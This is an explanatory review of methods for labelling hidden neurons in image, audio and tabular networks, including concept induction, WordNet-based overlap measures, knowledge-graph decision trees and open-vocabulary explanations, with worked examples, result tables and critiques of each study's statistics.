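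The group's network sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchen, highway and skyscraper, with 86% accuracy. For each of the 64 neurons in a late layer, the procedure is:

1. Run 1,370 photographs from ADE20K through the network and record the neuron's activations.
2. Put photographs with more than 80% of the neuron's highest activation in the positive set and those with less than 20% in the negative set. Leave out the rest.
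3. Take the objects that people have labelled in each photograph, and match each name to the identical name in a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.
4. Search for a class, or a logical combination of classes, that fits the positive photographs and not the negative ones.
5. Find new pictures of the best candidate with Google Images, and check whether they activate the neuron.

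Step 4 ranks the candidates by coverage, the share of photographs that a candidate puts on the correct side:

```
coverage = (positives that fit + negatives that don't fit) / (all positives and negatives)
```

Suppose we have seven photographs and the neuron's highest activation is 10:

| Photograph | Activation | Labelled objects | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | car, crosswalk, building | positive |
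| B | 9 | bicycle, crosswalk | positive |
| C | 8.5 | bus, building | positive |
| D | 5 | crosswalk, tree | left out |
| E | 1 | building, tree | negative |
| F | 0.5 | bed, lamp | negative |
| G | 0 | sink, mirror | negative |

"Crosswalk" fits two of the three positives and no negatives, so its coverage is (2 + 3)/6, or 0.83. "Building" also fits two positives, but it fits one negative, so its coverage is 0.67. "Vehicle" has a coverage of 1. Nobody labelled any photograph "vehicle", but the program can find the concept because the hierarchy places cars, bicycles and buses under it.

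The cut-offs can be set differently. An early version of the work, *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (2023), tried a cut-off of 50% of the highest activation for the positive set. In the example, that would add photograph D to the positives, and "vehicle" and "crosswalk" would tie at 0.86.

In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction over Background Knowledge*, Dalal (2024) describes confirming a label by downloading 200 pictures for it and running 80% of them through the network. The label is confirmed if at least 80% of those pictures activate the neuron. The remaining pictures are used in a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether the label's pictures tend to rank higher in activation than pictures found with other labels.

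### Results for scene classifiers

Dalal compared concept induction with two other sources of labels for the same 64 neurons. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to pick labels from 20,000 common English words. GPT-4 was given the object labels of the positive and negative photographs and asked to name what distinguished the two groups.

| Source of labels | Confirmed | Also significant (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
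| Concept induction | 20 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 |

By these counts GPT-4 did better than concept induction, although Dalal concludes that concept induction consistently outperforms the other methods. One argument for concept induction is that some of GPT-4's labels, such as "living room" and "dining room", are the network's own classes. They explain less than a label such as "crosswalk", which names something the network might use to recognise a street.

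High coverage did not guarantee a good label. "Crosswalk" and "river water" had almost the same coverage, 0.994 and 0.995, but 89% of new crosswalk pictures activated the neuron with that label, compared with 32% of the river pictures. Unequal numbers of positive and negative photographs could explain this. If a neuron has 5 positive and 995 negative photographs, a label that fits none of them has a coverage of 0.995. Averaging the success rates on the two sets would avoid the problem by giving that label 0.5.

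Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network and the SUN2012 photographs. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of those passed the statistical test. They compare their 32 with 19 in the original study, but that 19 counts only the neurons that passed the test. The original study's count before the test was 20, so the comparison should be 32 with 20 before the test, or 29 with 19 after it.

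The method therefore works on a second dataset, but several of the labels are the same or nearly the same. Six of the 32 neurons received the label "snowy mountain" and a seventh received "snow, mountain", and snowy mountains are one of the network's ten classes. These seven neurons may only show that a late layer already separates the classes.

### What else activates the neuron

A label can fit a neuron's top photographs but not most of what activates it. In the SUN2012 study, the confirmed neurons also activated for an average of 53% of the pictures found with other labels. The neuron labelled "fence" activated for 99% of fence pictures and 78% of the others. Since confirmation doesn't depend on the other pictures, a neuron that activated for 85% of all pictures would probably pass with almost any label.

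The statistical test rules out some of these cases. In the original study, it rejected "building", whose neuron activated for 81% of building pictures and 73% of others. But it accepted "slope", whose neuron activated for 91% of slope pictures and 69% of others. A significant result shows that activations tend to be higher for pictures with the label, but it doesn't show that the neuron is specific to that label.

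Even the most specific neuron in the SUN2012 study is a poor crosswalk detector. In the statistical test, it activated for 95% of pictures with crosswalks and 23% of pictures without them. If one picture in 50 shows a crosswalk, only about 8% of the pictures that activate this neuron will show one.

These figures understate how specific the neurons are, because they appear to count any activation above zero, judging by the reported medians. The crosswalk neuron's median activation was 3.2 for crosswalk pictures and 0 for the others, so a higher cut-off would separate the two groups much better.

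To deal with the problem, Dalal planned to measure how often other pictures exceed 0, 20%, 40% and 60% of a neuron's highest activation. A user who saw a high activation could then look up how likely it was to come from something else. Dalal also proposed combining neurons, because if two neurons are both labeled "building", activating both is stronger evidence that a picture shows a building than activating only one. With 64 neurons there are 2^64 possible groups, so the plan was to combine only neurons with related labels. Dalal planned to check the results against objects that paid online workers identified in 1,050 photographs.

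### Plants and sounds

Other studies have applied concept induction to data without labelled objects. Image networks can sometimes identify a weed or a crop disease from a small patch of background that shows little or none of the plant. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) investigated which features of such patches activate neurons. They measured properties such as edge strength and texture, divided the range of each measurement into intervals, and built a graph with the intervals as classes.

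They covered five datasets, five patch positions and four networks at three depths. Of 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a type of measurement, 48,013 produced a description they could test on held-out patches. They accepted a description if patches that fit it had significantly higher activations and the difference was at least medium-sized. This left 13,164, or 27.4% of those tested. The acceptance rate averaged 40% in the middle layers and 12% in the deepest ones.

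The researchers describe no correction for multiple tests, and chance alone would make about 2,400 of the 48,013 results significant at the 5% level. But about 22,300 were significant before they applied the size requirement, so chance cannot explain most of them. Edge measurements did best, with 64.5% accepted, but the researchers tested them only in the middle layers, where most measurements did well. That makes it hard to say which measurements matter most. The descriptions are also ranges of a measurement, which most people would find harder to interpret than "crosswalk".

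In *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, Das and Hitzler (2026) turned measurements of three-second audio clips into tags such as "bright", "noisy" and "soft". They studied 32 neurons in each of two networks, one that classifies music genres and one that classifies instruments. They labelled one neuron in the genre network "bright and not rich".

| Study | Neurons analysed | Confirmed | Also significant |
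|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, ADE20K | 64 | 20 | 19 |
| Scenes, SUN2012 | 64 | 32 | 29 |
| Music genres | 32 | 9 | 7 |
| Instruments | 28 (4 never activated) | 10 | 9 |

The audio results are not directly comparable with the others. A clip had to reach 60% of the neuron's highest activation to count, which is a stricter threshold than in the other tests, but only half of the matching clips had to reach it. Each neuron's test used only ten matching clips, so a neuron that responds to 40% of such clips, and should therefore fail, would pass about 37% of the time by chance. The tags also have no hierarchy, so the program could not find a broader concept the way it found "vehicle" in the example.

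### WordNet concepts for neurons and groups of neurons

Concept induction uses only whether an object is in the picture. Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also use its position. They matched the object labels in Broden to WordNet and combined the outlines of narrower concepts, such as "cat" and "dog", into outlines of broader ones, such as "animal". This raised the number of available concepts from 672 to 1,177 without new labelling.

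The pair, at the University of Pisa, then compare each concept's outlines with the areas where a neuron is most active. They use two measures:

```
overlap (IoU)  =  area that is both active and concept  /  area that is either
recall         =  area that is both active and concept  /  area of the concept
```

Suppose roofs cover 50 pixels and a neuron is active on 40 of them and on 160 other pixels. Its recall for "roof" is 40/50, or 0.8, but its overlap is 40/210, or 0.19. Recall can therefore identify several unrelated concepts that activate the same neuron, where a single best label would omit all but one. But recall is easy to inflate, since a neuron that was active everywhere would have a recall of 1 for every concept.

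A neuron's label depends on the measure used to choose it. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, the best concept by overlap was "house", with a score of only 0.098. The best by recall was "bandstand" (0.631), followed by "pavilion" and "shed". All of these are structures with roofs, and a user who saw the results of only one measure would get a narrower idea of what the neuron detects.

The method also works for weighted combinations of neurons, which the researchers train much like a linear concept detector. It can also link neurons in successive layers whose concepts are close in WordNet. In AlexNet, an older image network, one linked group had 27 neurons for clothing concepts such as "shirt" and "sweater". When the researchers switched off this whole group, the network's accuracy fell by eight percentage points for clothing stores, six for gift shops and five for dressing rooms, while most other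 classes changed little. Switching off only the neurons for "jersey" had a smaller and less specific effect.

This experiment is stronger evidence for the labels than a match with pictures, because it shows that the neurons affect related classes. None of the concept-induction studies described here switched off neurons in this way. Switching off 27 random neurons from the same layers would be a useful further control.

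### Decision trees over graph properties

Sometimes each input is an entry in a knowledge graph. In *Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability of Deep Learning*, d'Aquin and Klochko (2025) studied a network that predicts from a painter's biography whether a major museum shows the painter's work. Each painter's entry in DBpedia, a graph derived from Wikipedia, lists properties such as nationality and artistic movement.

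For each neuron, the method takes the 20 inputs with the highest activations and the 20 with the lowest. It collects their properties from the knowledge graph, following links up to two steps, and trains a decision tree to tell the two groups apart. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and its depth is limited so that people can read it. The tree serves as an approximate definition of what the neuron represents, and its accuracy serves as a measure of how interpretable the neuron is in terms of that graph. One tree had an accuracy of 92.5%, and its first question was whether the painter belonged to the socialist realism movement.

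A single neuron may be the wrong thing to label, because it often responds to several unrelated features and a single feature may involve many neurons. The researchers therefore also tested two ways of extracting better units from a layer:

- A **self-organising map** finds typical activations. It starts with a 5-by-5 grid of vectors and repeatedly moves the one closest to an input's activation, along with its neighbours on the grid, towards that activation. Each vector ends up representing a cluster of similar inputs.
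- A **sparse autoencoder** is a small extra network that turns an activation into a longer list of numbers and back again. Its training penalises errors in the reconstruction and also penalises having many active numbers in the list. Ideally, each number then stands for one feature. Here the list was three times as long as the activation.

The main test used a network that predicts the formation energy of materials, and a graph of their physical properties. These are the accuracies of trees with only one question, for the best 16 trees in each of seven layers:

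| Units | Average over layers | Lowest layer | Highest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neurons | 76.8% | 74.3% | 81.4% |
| Self-organising maps | 84.1% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Sparse autoencoders | 80.4% | 78.0% | 83.5% |

Plain neurons did worst in every layer. Selection may explain some of the gap, because a sparse autoencoder has three times as many units from which to choose the best 16. In a layer with only 16 neurons, the average for plain neurons includes all of them, while the autoencoder's average includes only the best third of its units.

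All three figures probably also include chance matches, because a tree can choose among many properties and d'Aquin and Klochko describe no held-out test. Suppose 100 independent yes-or-no properties have nothing to do with a neuron. On 40 examples, each would typically sort about half correctly, but the best of the 100 would reach about 72%, not far below the 77% for plain neurons. Training trees on shuffled high and low labels would show how much accuracy chance produces with the real graph, and testing the original trees on new inputs would show which definitions still predict whether a neuron's activation is high or low.

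### The limits of the vocabulary

Low accuracy may mean either that the neuron represents nothing people would recognise or that the graph lacks the right property. d'Aquin and Klochko see the second possibility as useful, since a feature without a description could suggest what to add to the graph.

Dalal and colleagues rely on the size of their hierarchy, but its two million classes offer less choice than that number suggests, because a class can distinguish photographs only if it includes an object that people have labelled in them. Matching by name also brings in the graph's errors and ambiguities.

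*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removes much of this restriction. The user writes any list of concepts, and a segmentation model marks them in the pictures. It can mark even concepts it wasn't specifically trained to find. A program then searches for the combination of up to three concepts, such as "(cat and white) or dog", that best overlaps the neuron's active areas. It does this separately for five ranges of activation, so the user also gets a description of what activates the neuron weakly. In the lowest range, however, the search often returns an uninformative label.

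For 512 neurons in a scene classifier, the model's outlines worked about as well as human ones. In the highest activation range, the average overlap was 0.079 using the model's outlines and 0.070 using human ones. Both overlaps are low, so even the best description misses most of the active area or covers a lot of inactive area.

The advantage was larger for a network that identifies birds, for which the researchers had no suitable outlines drawn by people. The older method had to use ADE20K's pictures instead and produced labels such as "pool table". In a 100-person study, participants rated its descriptions 1.51 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.30 for the open-vocabulary descriptions.

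The new method makes the user depend on a segmentation model that is hard to inspect, which Dalal and colleagues wanted to avoid. In the highest activation range, only 56% of the labels were the same with human and model outlines. Some of the differences are harmless, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what is probably the same object. La Rosa and Gilpin searched WordNet for broader concepts that would cover both labels in such pairs, but this worked for only 4% of the concepts. WordNet did not connect "cushion" and "pillow", for example.

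Users can also add concepts to an open list during the analysis. One neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, but ADE20K has no such label, so the search had returned "trade name". When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the overlap rose. They argue that users can't force a label on a neuron this way, because the program discards any concept that overlaps less than the existing ones. But a new concept can still overlap more by chance, and this becomes more likely as users add more concepts. A user can guard against this by choosing the concepts on half of the pictures and measuring the overlap on the other half.
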